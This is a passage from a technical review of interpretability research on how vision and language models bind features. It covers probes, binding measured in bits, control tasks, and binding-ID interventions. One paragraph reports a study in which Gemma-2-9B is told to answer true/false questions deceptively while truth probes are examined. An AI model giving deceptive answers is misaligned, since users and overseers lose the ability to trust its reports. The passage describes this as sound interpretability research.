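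As a check, they trained new encoders only to detect which attributes were present, not which object had them. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Both scores are well below CLIP's but above the 50% that features alone would allow, so even these encoders seem to have kept some information about which attributes belonged to which object.

CLIP can give the correct caption and a swapped caption the same score even when its image and text encoders both preserve the pairings. Suppose an image's vector is f + p, where f represents the features and p represents how they are paired. Suppose also that the correct caption's vector is g + q and the swapped caption's is g − q, where g represents the features named in both. The image's dot product with the correct caption exceeds its dot product with the swapped caption by 2q · (f + p). If q is at right angles to both f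 and p, this difference is zero, however strongly each vector encodes the pairing.

Koishigarina and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the caption vectors by a matrix A before the comparison. They trained A to score correct captions above swapped ones and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy on held-out scenes rose from near chance to 94–97%. A matrix can rearrange the information in a caption's vector but cannot add information about which colour goes with which shape, so CLIP must already have encoded the pairings.

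This explanation fits the failure with simple scenes well, but it fits photos less well. On the captions with swapped attributes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a matrix trained on a large set of photos raised accuracy only from 63% to 69%. Retraining the encoders with altered captions raised it to 71%, so poor alignment between the encoders may not be the main difficulty with photos. The image probes also became less accurate in crowded scenes, falling from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many.

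### Wrong answers from models that hold the right pairing

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for the same gap between representation and answer in language models. Each text listed eight entities and gave each a different action word as its task. After 64 random tokens, the model had to name the task of one entity. The researchers drew new pairings for every trial, so the model could not rely on stored associations.

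The experiment covered 16 open models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters, and was repeated three times for each. Qwen2.5-14B was right in 97.9% of trials, while Pythia-410M was right in 10.9%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight tasks in the text.

Each run had 600 trials, split into three sets of 200. The researchers used the first set to train a linear probe at the last token of the question, and the second to choose the layer. They then retrained the probe at that layer on both sets and tested it on the third. The main measure was how often the probe predicted the correct task in trials where the model had given a wrong one.

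Two models made too few errors for this measurement. Across the other 14, the probe was right in an average of about 32% of the trials the model got wrong. This is 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.1 to 29.6 points. Results ranged from 8% for Pythia-410M to 65% for OPT-1.3B, with a median of 29%. A probe that had no information about the pairing but always avoided the model's wrong answer would be right about one time in seven, or 14.3%, which is still far below the average.

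A probe might also succeed by picking a task that is easy to read for some other reason, such as being the most recent. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. The probe's answers changed to match the entity being asked about, beating the baseline by 37 points on average. But these results include trials that the models answered correctly, so they are better evidence of what the probe reads in general than of what it reads when a model fails.

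So some errors occur even though the correct pairing is available at the last token. But in about two-thirds of the failed trials, the probe was also wrong. In those trials, the model may have lost the pairing, never formed it, or encoded it in a way that a linear probe cannot read.

The researchers then tried to repair the errors, using six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they subtracted the average activation for the model's answer from the average for the probe's answer, and added a vector in that direction at the last token. They used the probe's answer whether or not it was correct. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 16.8 percentage points on average. The table shows five of these models, along with two controls that instead added a random vector of the same length or a vector towards the correct answer.

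| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired: probe's answer | Errors repaired: random direction | Errors repaired: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

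The repair also made between 3% and 36% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model. In a separate replication on four small models from outside the Pythia family, with the layer and strength chosen in advance, it corrected at most 19% of errors.

The improvement confirms that the probe's answer is useful, but it is weaker evidence about how the model stores the pairing. Pushing an activation towards a word can make the model output that word whether or not the model had linked it to the entity. The last column of the table illustrates this, because the researchers supplied the correct answer themselves. The evidence that a model held the right pairing when it failed therefore comes from the probe's accuracy rather than from the repair.

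The gap largely disappeared when a later instruction in the text replaced an entity's task with a new one. The probe then did little better than the baseline on the trials the model got wrong. These errors may well reflect a pairing that the model failed to update.

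## Decoding tests and how much binding a representation carries

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because how accurate a probe can be without binding information varies between tests. Huang and colleagues instead measure binding in bits, which lets them subtract the information that the features alone give about the objects.

### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues describe each scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code F has an entry for every feature, and the object code O has an entry for every combination of features. The two scenes with swapped colours have the same feature code but different object codes.

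| Scene | F (red, blue, square, circle) | O (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| red circle and blue square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. If these two scenes are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit and H(F) is 0, because F never changes.

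Let Z be a representation of the scene, such as an activation, and let H(O|Z) be the uncertainty about O that remains for someone who knows Z. The binding information in Z is the amount by which Z reduces the uncertainty:

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z).

In the example, adding the feature vectors gives the same Z for both scenes, so Z contains 0 bits of binding information. Smolensky's matrices differ between the scenes, so they contain 1 bit.

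When the features vary from scene to scene, I(O;Z) also counts information that has nothing to do with pairing. Suppose that each picture contains one object, which is equally likely to be any of the four combinations. H(O) is then 2 bits. A representation that only lists the features also contains 2 bits about O, because "red" and "square" can only belong to the one object. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate the binding information beyond features:

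I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z).

The subtraction works because O determines F, so the information Z carries about O is the information it carries about F plus whatever it adds about O once F is known. For the single objects, the subtraction gives 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If all the pictures contain the same features, there is nothing to subtract. *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, proposes a test set based on this principle, in which each pair of images has the same features bound in different ways.

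The result depends on which features the researcher lists. For example, O only records whether a combination is present, so a scene with two red squares has the same O as a scene with one, unless location is one of the listed features.

### From a probe's errors to bits

Researchers who generate their own pictures can calculate H(O) exactly but not H(O|Z), because they do not know the true probability of each object code given an activation. A probe estimates these probabilities, and its cross-entropy measures how good the estimate is. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct object code. For a single prediction, the loss is 0.15 bits if q is 0.9, 1 bit if it is 0.5, and 3.3 bits if it is 0.1.

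The probe's cross-entropy equals H(O|Z) plus a term for the difference between its probabilities and the true ones. This term is never negative, so H(O) minus the cross-entropy cannot exceed I(O;Z). Apart from sampling error, a probe can therefore underestimate the binding information in a representation but not overestimate it.

The estimate of information beyond features lacks this guarantee because it is the difference between two other estimates. If the probe for F misses some of the information about the features, too little is subtracted and the result is too high. A cautious reader can instead subtract H(F), the most information that any representation could contain about the features.

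With 64 possible objects, there are far too many object codes for a probe to give each its own probability. Huang and colleagues therefore train a separate yes-or-no probe for each object, give it the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list as input, and add up the losses. The earlier answers help because objects do not occur independently. For example, if every picture contains 18 objects, then once 18 earlier answers are yes, the remaining objects must be absent. Removing the earlier answers raised the loss of one set of probes from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

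### What the probes found in DINOv2

The main experiment used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without labels. Each picture uses six of eight colours and six of eight shapes. It contains 18 of the 36 possible combinations, placed at random without overlap, and every chosen colour and shape occurs at least once. The test pictures use 131 different sets of colours and shapes, so H(F) is 7.0 bits. For each set, there are about 8.06 billion ways to choose the 18 objects, which adds 32.9 bits and brings H(O) to 39.9 bits. None of the 131 sets occurs in the training pictures, so memorising whole scenes would not help.

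| Probe | Input | Bits about the objects | Bits beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | summary token | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Quadratic | summary token | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Deep network | summary token | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| Attention | all patch tokens | 36.8 | 31.0 |
| *Maximum possible* | | *39.9* | *32.9* |

A perfect record of the features alone would provide 7.0 bits, so the linear probe's 5.7 bits are not evidence of binding. Huang and colleagues subtract the 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe decodes from the same token, which leaves 0.3 bits. A linear probe decodes only 2.6 bits of feature information, and subtracting that instead would leave 3.1 bits, so the exact result depends on the choice of feature probe.

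A quadratic probe multiplies pairs of coordinates and then adds the products. It recovered 17.9 bits, of which at least 10.9 would have to come from binding even if the summary token recorded the features perfectly. The linear probe received the same token, so the difference between the two results reflects how the token encodes the pairings rather than how many it contains. This difference is also evidence against a plain tensor product code in the summary token, because a linear probe should have been able to read such a code.

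Another version of the quadratic probe hints at how the representation encodes binding. It has one matrix for each colour and one for each shape. To detect a red square, it multiplies the activation by the matrix for red and by the matrix for square, then takes the dot product of the two results. It uses the same matrix for red to detect a red circle. This probe has a sixth as many parameters as the ordinary quadratic probe, but still recovers 15.5 bits.

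A code based on location would produce this pattern. Suppose the token records where each colour and each shape occurs, with (1, 0) for the left and (0, 1) for the right. With a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, the entries for red and square are both (1, 0), so their dot product is 1. The entry for circle is (0, 1), so its dot product with red's entry is 0. A linear probe cannot make this comparison, because when objects can appear on either side, "red on the left" is as likely to go with a square as with a circle, and no fixed weighting of the coordinates shows whether the two locations match. This is only one code that would fit the results, and Huang and colleagues do not show that DINOv2 uses it.

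The deep network recovered only 1.5 bits more than the quadratic probe, although it had about 46 times as many parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token contains less than half of the available binding information. Because a probe can only give a lower bound on the information in the token, this conclusion assumes that the deep network recovered most of it.

The attention probe reads the patch tokens instead. For each object, it learns a query vector and scores every patch by its dot product with the query. It then averages the patches, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and applies a quadratic readout to the average. It finds 92% of the binding information. When the object was in the picture, the patch with the highest weight almost always lay on that object. So the final layer's patch tokens contain the pairings, but about half of them are either missing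 from the summary token or encoded there in a form that the other probes cannot read.

However, this task is easy for the attention probe because the objects in the pictures do not overlap, so the probe only has to find a patch where both features are present. This is binding by shared location, and it does not show that the model links features in different patches.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in SigLIP, an image-and-text model like CLIP. A linear probe on the summary token matched colour and shape correctly 59% of the time with 10 to 19 distracting objects, and 41% of the time with 40 or more. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised accuracy by at most six percentage points, so the probe's linearity was not the main problem. Linear probes that focused on one part of the picture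 were right 97–99% of the time.

Crowding may also explain why linear probes decoded the pairings almost perfectly from CLIP's image vector in Koishigarina and colleagues' experiment but failed on DINOv2's summary token. The CLIP scenes contained two objects, compared with 18 in the DINOv2 scenes.

Huang and colleagues also compared several models directly, using the summary token together with the average of the patch tokens. On pictures with up to seven colours and seven shapes, this representation contained 42% of the binding information beyond features in DINOv2-Large, 48% in CLIP, and 56% in a version of CLIP that takes larger images. These results support the view that CLIP's trouble with swapped captions does not come from a complete lack of pairing information in its image vectors. On photographs, the three models scored between 40% and 47%, but these figures are less certain because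 they had to estimate the entropy by assuming that objects occur independently.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

The features of a real object often lie in different patches. If a car has a red bonnet and a flat tyre, a model has to represent that the two patches belong to the same car before it can link "red" with "flat tyre". To test whether models represent this, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide from the activations of two patches whether both belonged to the same object. They used photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with labelled object outlines.

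The best probe calculated a score by multiplying coordinates of one patch's activation by coordinates of the other's. It reached 90.2% accuracy about three-quarters of the way through DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would have been 72.6% accurate, and a single cut-off on the distance between the two activations was 77.2% accurate.

Li and colleagues take the much poorer results of a linear probe as evidence that the model encodes this relation quadratically. But their linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, so it would fail with almost any encoding. Suppose patches on one car score a and patches on another score b. The probe accepts same-car pairs from both cars only if 2a and 2b are both above its threshold. Then a + b is also above the threshold, so the probe wrongly accepts a pair with one patch from each car.

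The quadratic probe was more accurate than a probe that first sorts each patch into a class, such as "car" or "boat", so the activations distinguish more than kinds of object. But they do not always distinguish similar objects from each other. In a test image with two identical red cars, the probe increasingly treated patches from both cars as parts of the same object towards the last layer.

The attention pattern may retain the information that separates such objects. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reports that, within an attention head, patches on the same object tend to attend to the same region of the image. Grouping patches by the part of the attention calculation that helps produce this pattern gave a score of 0.615 for agreement with the true objects, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.289 when patches were grouped by their final-layer features.

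Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that probes are less likely to recognise that two patches belong to the same object the further apart the patches are. The probability falls roughly exponentially with distance, then levels off above zero. This held for objects of different sizes, three kinds of probe, two datasets, and both DINO and CLIP models. This decline can explain why the probes do worse on large objects, and suggests that much of the 90% accuracy comes from nearby pairs of patches.

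Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's performance depends on this information. They used the trained probe to extract a "binding" component from each patch's activation, shuffled these components among the patches of an image, and retrained simple classifiers to mark out the objects. The score for overlap with the true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The score for marking out kinds of object, which does not require telling two cars apart, fell from 44.1% to 39.2%.

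When Li and colleagues instead gave every patch the average component of its true object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0%. Some improvement was to be expected because this used the correct outlines. The drop after shuffling is better evidence, although the component may also contain ordinary features such as colour or class, as the lower score for kinds of object suggests. Shuffling an equally large random component would show how much of the damage came from disturbing the activations in general. Li and colleagues say they do not establish a causal link between object binding and performance.

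### Intact and scrambled outlines

A probe might group patches just because they are close together or look alike. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) tested whether models also use continuity, the Gestalt principle that parts of an unbroken line or outline probably belong together.

Their pictures contained two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart. Colour, texture and shape could not separate the blobs, and the small gap made distance less useful. They trained Li and colleagues' quadratic probe on these pictures, then tested it on new ones and on two kinds of scrambled picture. In one kind, they rotated each patch that contained part of a blob. In the other, they shuffled each blob's patches among the places it occupied. Both changes break the outline but keep the same set of patches in the same area.

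| Model | Intact blobs | Scrambled blobs |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet-supervised (16-pixel patches) | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| CLIP (16-pixel patches) | 91.3% | 81.3% |

The table gives the result from each model's best layer and the better of the two scrambled results. Guessing would score about 50%. Scrambling lowers accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points, which is consistent with the models using continuity. But the probe was trained only on intact blobs, so part of the drop may occur because scrambled blobs look unfamiliar. Most of the accuracy above chance remains after scrambling, so much of it must come from other cues, such as distance.

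MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, did best of all the models in Tartaglini and Lepori's experiment. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a larger MAE model reached only 76.3%, compared with 82.9% for CLIP and 84.2% for a model trained with labels. Li and colleagues concluded that models learn to bind objects only with certain kinds of training. But since MAE did so well in the other experiment, it may have trouble with the varied objects in photographs rather than with grouping itself.

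Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They moved or rotated a patch on the edge of a blob and measured how much attention it received from its neighbours. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended to the patch much more when it completed the outline. Replacing the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. In at least one layer of each model, this difference was typically larger than for random sets of heads from the same layers. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the random sets may have included other heads that respond to continuity. The experiment also measures only the effect on the probe, so it gives evidence about how the model computes the signal but doesn't test whether the model uses it.

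These experiments test whether a model groups patches that belong to the same object, not whether it binds features. The two blobs have the same colour and shape, so the model cannot pair a colour with the wrong shape. By Huang and colleagues' measure, such a picture contains no binding information beyond features unless location counts as a feature. A model could group all the patches correctly without encoding their colour. Conversely, the attention probe on DINOv2 can find a red square from a single patch, without information about which other patches belong to the square. Feature binding requires grouping when one patch shows the colour and another shows the shape, because the model then has to connect them.

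### Could the probe be doing the binding itself?

A picture determines which objects it shows, so the raw pixels in Huang and colleagues' experiment already contain all 39.9 bits. A powerful probe could learn to recognise the objects from the pixels without DINOv2. Huang and colleagues also prove that later layers cannot add binding information, as they measure it, because each layer computes its output from the output of the one before.

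A network can turn the information into a form that simpler calculations can use. The most powerful probe therefore gives the best estimate of I(O;Z), but a weak probe gives better evidence of what the network has already worked out. The gap between the linear and quadratic probes indicates that anything reading the summary token must multiply coordinates to recover most of the pairings.

Limiting a probe to a single token also helps, because the probe then cannot collect features from several tokens and match them itself. The summary token in a vision transformer starts out the same for every picture, so the network must have moved into it any information about the objects that it contains. *Legible Failures* used linear probes that read only the last token of the question. Even if this token contained all eight pairs and the name of the entity, a linear probe could not have used the name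 to select the right pair, so the model must have done at least part of the selection.

These arguments are weaker for the attention probe because it searches all the patches and multiplies coordinates within the patch it finds. If a patch contains "red" and "square" separately, the probe itself applies the rule that features in the same place belong together. Training the same probe on the raw patches and on an untrained network could measure the probe's contribution. If it did almost as well there, its success with DINOv2 would reveal little about what DINOv2 had learned.

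### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The language model was not trained on these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy on both tasks has low selectivity, so its success on the real task is weak evidence that the model encodes parts of speech.

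They found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. A bilinear probe multiplies the coordinates of two activations, as Li and colleagues' quadratic probe does. The finding somewhat supports Li and colleagues' choice of probe, although identifying parts of speech is a very different task from grouping patches.

Two later papers question the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, but always has the same label in the control task. The best way to do the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which is a poor model of the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74% on the control task, only 20 percentage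 points below its score on the real one. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One explanation is that an activation that identifies the word contains everything needed to determine the word's label, even if the label was assigned at random.

When a probe decodes a pairing, it might be computing that pairing from features the model encoded separately. This is a bigger concern than memorisation, because a probe cannot memorise that Alice goes with France if researchers draw new pairings for every text or picture. A control task based on memorising labels is a poor test of whether the probe can compute pairings.

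A more useful control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation taken from a language model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the correct labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, so they had learned more than position.

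The equivalent for colours and shapes would be to shuffle the object codes among pictures with the same feature code. A probe trained on the shuffled codes could still learn which combinations are possible given the colours and shapes present, but not which ones are in the picture. Its score would show how well that kind of probe can do from the features alone. Huang and colleagues make the same comparison by subtracting I(F;Z), but shuffling would use the same probe and task for both measurements.

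### Information the model may not use

Even a well-controlled probe only shows that information is present. Researchers often confuse whether a probe can read a feature from a model's representation with whether the model uses that representation to produce its output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates these claims; only an intervention can test the second. In simple scenes, CLIP represents how features are paired but makes almost no use of these pairings when it compares an image with a caption.

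A probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this with a probe for whether factual statements are true. They told the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's answer.

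The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would have produced fewer than one. The researchers removed small sets of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Sets of the same size changed about 6% if their features ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% if the researchers chose them at random. The table compares sets of 16 features each.

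| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the probe's output when the model runs | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Greatest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features closest to the probe's direction affected the probe more than three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. Some of these features are seldom active, so they may contribute little in practice even though they closely match the probe's direction. The features in the first row, which takes activity into account, had the largest effect on the answers.

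Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed 18% of the model's answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. However, the attempt to identify the features behind this effect from the probe's weights alone failed. Almost all the changes were from "True" to "False", so removing the features biased the model towards one answer rather than making it more honest. The main experiments cover one model, one layer and a probe for truth, so the percentages do not apply to binding.

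The general problem does apply to binding probes, which can also combine a signal that the model uses with others that happen to predict the same pairing. Suppose a probe reads from a model's activations that a text pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand. A researcher can swap the pairing by changing only the part of the activations that the probe reads, then ask the model where Alice lives. If the model uses that part to match people with countries, it should now answer with a place in Thailand. Any other wrong answer would show only that the change had damaged the activations.

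## Intervention tests and the binding ID

Feng and Steinhardt made this kind of swap without training a probe. They gave LLaMA-30B, an open language model from Meta, a text in which Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand. They then changed the model's activations for Alice and Bob, leaving the text unchanged, and the model answered that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob lives in Paris. They reached this result in stages because it depends on a hypothesis about how the model stores pairings.

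### The binding ID hypothesis

A binding ID is a label shared by a person and the country the text pairs with that person. For example, Alice and France might share label 0, and Bob and Thailand label 1. If the hypothesis is right, the labels do not depend on which people or countries the text mentions, and only the label and the word itself in these activations affect the answer.

The main experiments used 100 texts, each with two people and two countries. Every name, country and capital was a single token. Each prompt ended with words such as "Bob lives in the city of", so the model's next token was its answer. Feng and Steinhardt treated the token right after each name as part of the name, because they found that both tokens held information about the pairing.

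### Replacing a name or a country

Their first prediction, which they call factorizability, is that replacing one activation changes one part of one pairing. Suppose a second text puts Carol in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan. A researcher replaces the activation at "France" in the first text with the activation at "Italy" from the second. Both countries belong to the first pair in their text, so both should carry the label 0. The model should now answer that Alice lives in Rome and still answer that Bob lives in Bangkok.

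If the model instead stored the pairing by putting Alice's name in the activation at "France", the activation at "Italy" would contain Carol's name. After the replacement, no country would match Alice, so the model should be unable to answer the question about her.

The results fitted the hypothesis. After Feng and Steinhardt replaced the first country, the model gave a high probability to the new country's capital when asked about the first person, and its answers about the second person stayed the same. After they replaced both the first name and the first country, the model paired the new name with the new country. When asked about the old name, it gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

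But a model that paired words by position would also pass this test, because the replacement country is in the same position as the original.

### Moving activations to other positions

The second prediction, position independence, is that the pairings stay the same when the activations change places. Testing this requires moving an activation without altering it, which is possible in LLaMA and Pythia models because they use rotary position embeddings.

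In these models, each attention layer rotates its queries and keys before comparing them. In two dimensions, a query at position m turns by an angle mθ and a key at position n turns by nθ, so their dot product depends on position only through the difference between m and n. The model applies this rotation only inside the attention calculation, not to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore rotate the key for "Alice" as if it were at Bob's position without changing the activation at "Alice".

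In the example, "Alice" is the first token and "Bob" is the tenth, counting the full stop. Feng and Steinhardt moved the first name forward and the second name back, one step at a time, until the names had swapped positions. They did the same with the countries. If position alone linked people to countries, either swap would have reversed the answers. Swapping the names left the probabilities almost unchanged, and swapping the countries changed them slightly.

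That small difference arose because a country became more probable as it moved towards the end of the text, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that this happens because rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens. They correct for it by subtracting each country's median log probability across questions about both people.

Suppose the log probabilities of the answers France and Thailand are −3 and −2 when the question is about Alice, and −5 and −1 when it is about Bob. Without the correction, the model wrongly picks Thailand for Alice. The medians are −4 for France and −1.5 for Thailand. Subtracting them gives 1 and −0.5 for Alice, and −1 and 0.5 for Bob, so the model now correctly picks France for Alice and Thailand for Bob. The correction cannot create a pairing between a person and a country, because it changes a country's score by the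 same amount for both people. But the corrected accuracy can be higher than the model's accuracy in normal use. All of Feng and Steinhardt's accuracies below include this correction.

### Mean interventions

Factorizability and position independence suggest that the activations contain a label, but not how the model combines it with the word. Feng and Steinhardt tested the simplest possibility, which is addition:

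- activation at a name = content vector for the name + binding vector for names in pair k
- activation at a country = content vector for the country + binding vector for countries in pair k

The binding vectors for names are b_E(0) and b_E(1), and those for countries are b_A(0) and b_A(1), where E stands for "entity" and A for "attribute". Alice and France share a binding ID, but their binding vectors, b_E(0) and b_A(0), can differ because the model only has to be able to match them.

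No one can read a binding vector directly from an activation, because it is mixed with the content. But its change from one pair to the next can be estimated by averaging. Take the average activation of the second name over many texts, and subtract the average activation of the first name. If the same names occur equally often in both places, their content vectors cancel, which leaves

Δ_E = b_E(1) − b_E(0).

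The same calculation for countries gives Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0). Feng and Steinhardt estimated both differences from 500 samples.

A mean intervention uses these differences to change the labels. Adding Δ_E to the activation at "Alice" gives

Alice + b_E(0) + b_E(1) − b_E(0) = Alice + b_E(1).

Alice now has Bob's label. Subtracting Δ_E from the activation at "Bob" gives Bob the label Alice had. The model should then match Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Exchanging the countries' labels instead should have the same effect. Exchanging both the people's and the countries' labels should restore the original pairs, because Alice and France then both have label 1, and Bob and Thailand both have label 0.

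| Labels exchanged | Alice, Bob | France, Thailand | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| countries | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| names | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| names and countries | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The accuracies count answers that match the original text. After a single exchange, the model was almost always wrong, so it consistently chose the other person's country. If the intervention had destroyed the information about the pairing, the model would have guessed between the two countries and been right about half the time.

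The most telling result is that changing either the names or the countries reverses the model's answers, but changing both restores them. This is what should happen if the answer depends on whether the name and the country have matching labels. If each change instead pushed the model towards the wrong country without affecting any match between labels, making both changes should push it even further the same way. The recovery is also hard to explain by damage, since damaging two sets of activations should not repair the answers.

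Feng and Steinhardt also added random vectors with the same lengths as the estimated differences. Accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. This control is fairly easy to pass, because the activations have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction will be almost at right angles to any particular direction the model uses.

### Three pairs and longer chains of reasoning

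With two pairs, swapping the names' labels produces the same wrong answers as swapping the countries' labels. With three pairs, the hypothesis predicts different wrong answers depending on which labels are moved. Suppose Carol lives in Italy and her pair has label 2. If each name takes the next label, and Carol takes label 0, the model should pair Alice with Thailand. If the countries' labels move this way instead, Italy takes label 0, so the model should pair Alice with Italy.

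Feng and Steinhardt rotated the labels in both directions and counted the answers that matched the predicted new pairs. The interventions had the expected effect on most tasks and worked better in larger models from the Pythia and LLaMA families. Feng and Steinhardt report binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested.

In a harder task, the model had to use the altered pairing as a step in further reasoning. The text described where two people lived, and the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan." Working out which colour Alice likes required linking Alice to France, France to Paris, and Paris to tan. Feng and Steinhardt used the larger LLaMA-65B for this task.

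Without intervention, the model's accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. Exchanging one set of labels reduced this to between 0.24 and 0.28, and exchanging both restored it to 0.71 and 0.77. The score compares only the two people's colours, so an accuracy of 0.24–0.28 means that the model preferred the other person's colour in 72–76% of cases. These rates are close to its accuracy without intervention, which suggests that the model reasoned from the altered pairing about as well as from the original one.

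Another test used statements with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Samuel from Italy likes swimming". Accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, at most 0.03 after one exchange, and at least 0.99 after both. These results held whichever term the question asked for. But one of the three terms was the same in both statements, as "Italy" is here. The model could therefore answer by pairing the other two, so the test does not show that all three share a label.

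### Binding vectors from other tasks

If binding IDs are abstract, a label from a text about fruit should work in a text about capitals. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt used texts that paired three people with three countries. They subtracted the estimated differences between labels from the second and third pairs, so that all three pairs had the same label. Accuracy fell to about chance (0.33). They then added the differences estimated in another task.

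| Source of the added vectors | Example of the source text | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| Parallel | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| Fruits | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The square is red. | 0.71 |
| Biographies | About Alice: (a description of her work) | 0.47 |
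| No vectors added | | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |

The parallel format names all the people before any of the countries. Vectors from this format worked almost as well as the task's own, so they cannot depend on each name sharing a sentence with only its own country. In the shapes task, the questions give a colour and ask for the shape, so the colour is the entity and the shape is the attribute. This puts the entity at the end of the sentence rather than the beginning. Vectors from the shapes task still restored much of the accuracy when Feng and Steinhardt added them to people's names.

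Vectors from the biographies were much less effective, although still better than chance. The attribute in that task is a description many tokens long, from which the model has to infer a person's occupation. A difference estimated at a single token therefore probably misses much of the information about the pairing. In a separate test, replacing only the first token of a description did not change the pairing, while replacing the person's name did.

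Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the model may reserve part of its activation space for binding vectors of any kind. The transfer is evidence that these tasks share a code, but all the texts are short lists of similar statements. It is less clear whether the same vectors would work in a story that mentions each person several times.

### An exception in multiple-choice questions

Binding IDs failed to explain the multiple-choice task in which the model had to match film reviews to lettered options. One text listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", while the other listed "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". "Negative" is the first option in both texts. If binding IDs explained the task, its activation would contain the same word and the same binding ID in both, so copying that activation from one text to the other would have no effect.

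In Feng and Steinhardt's test, however, copying only the end of each option line switched almost all the answers. This is the direct binding described earlier, in which the model stores the letter with the option instead of linking them through a shared label.

It is unclear why the model used a different method here. Word order does not explain it, since a letter comes before its option just as a name comes before its country. Feng and Steinhardt also used a different model for this task, Tulu-13B, because LLaMA-30B could not do it when the options came before the review. Tulu-13B had additional training to follow instructions, which may have encouraged direct binding. A fair comparison would test the same model on both tasks.

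### How binding IDs might emerge in training

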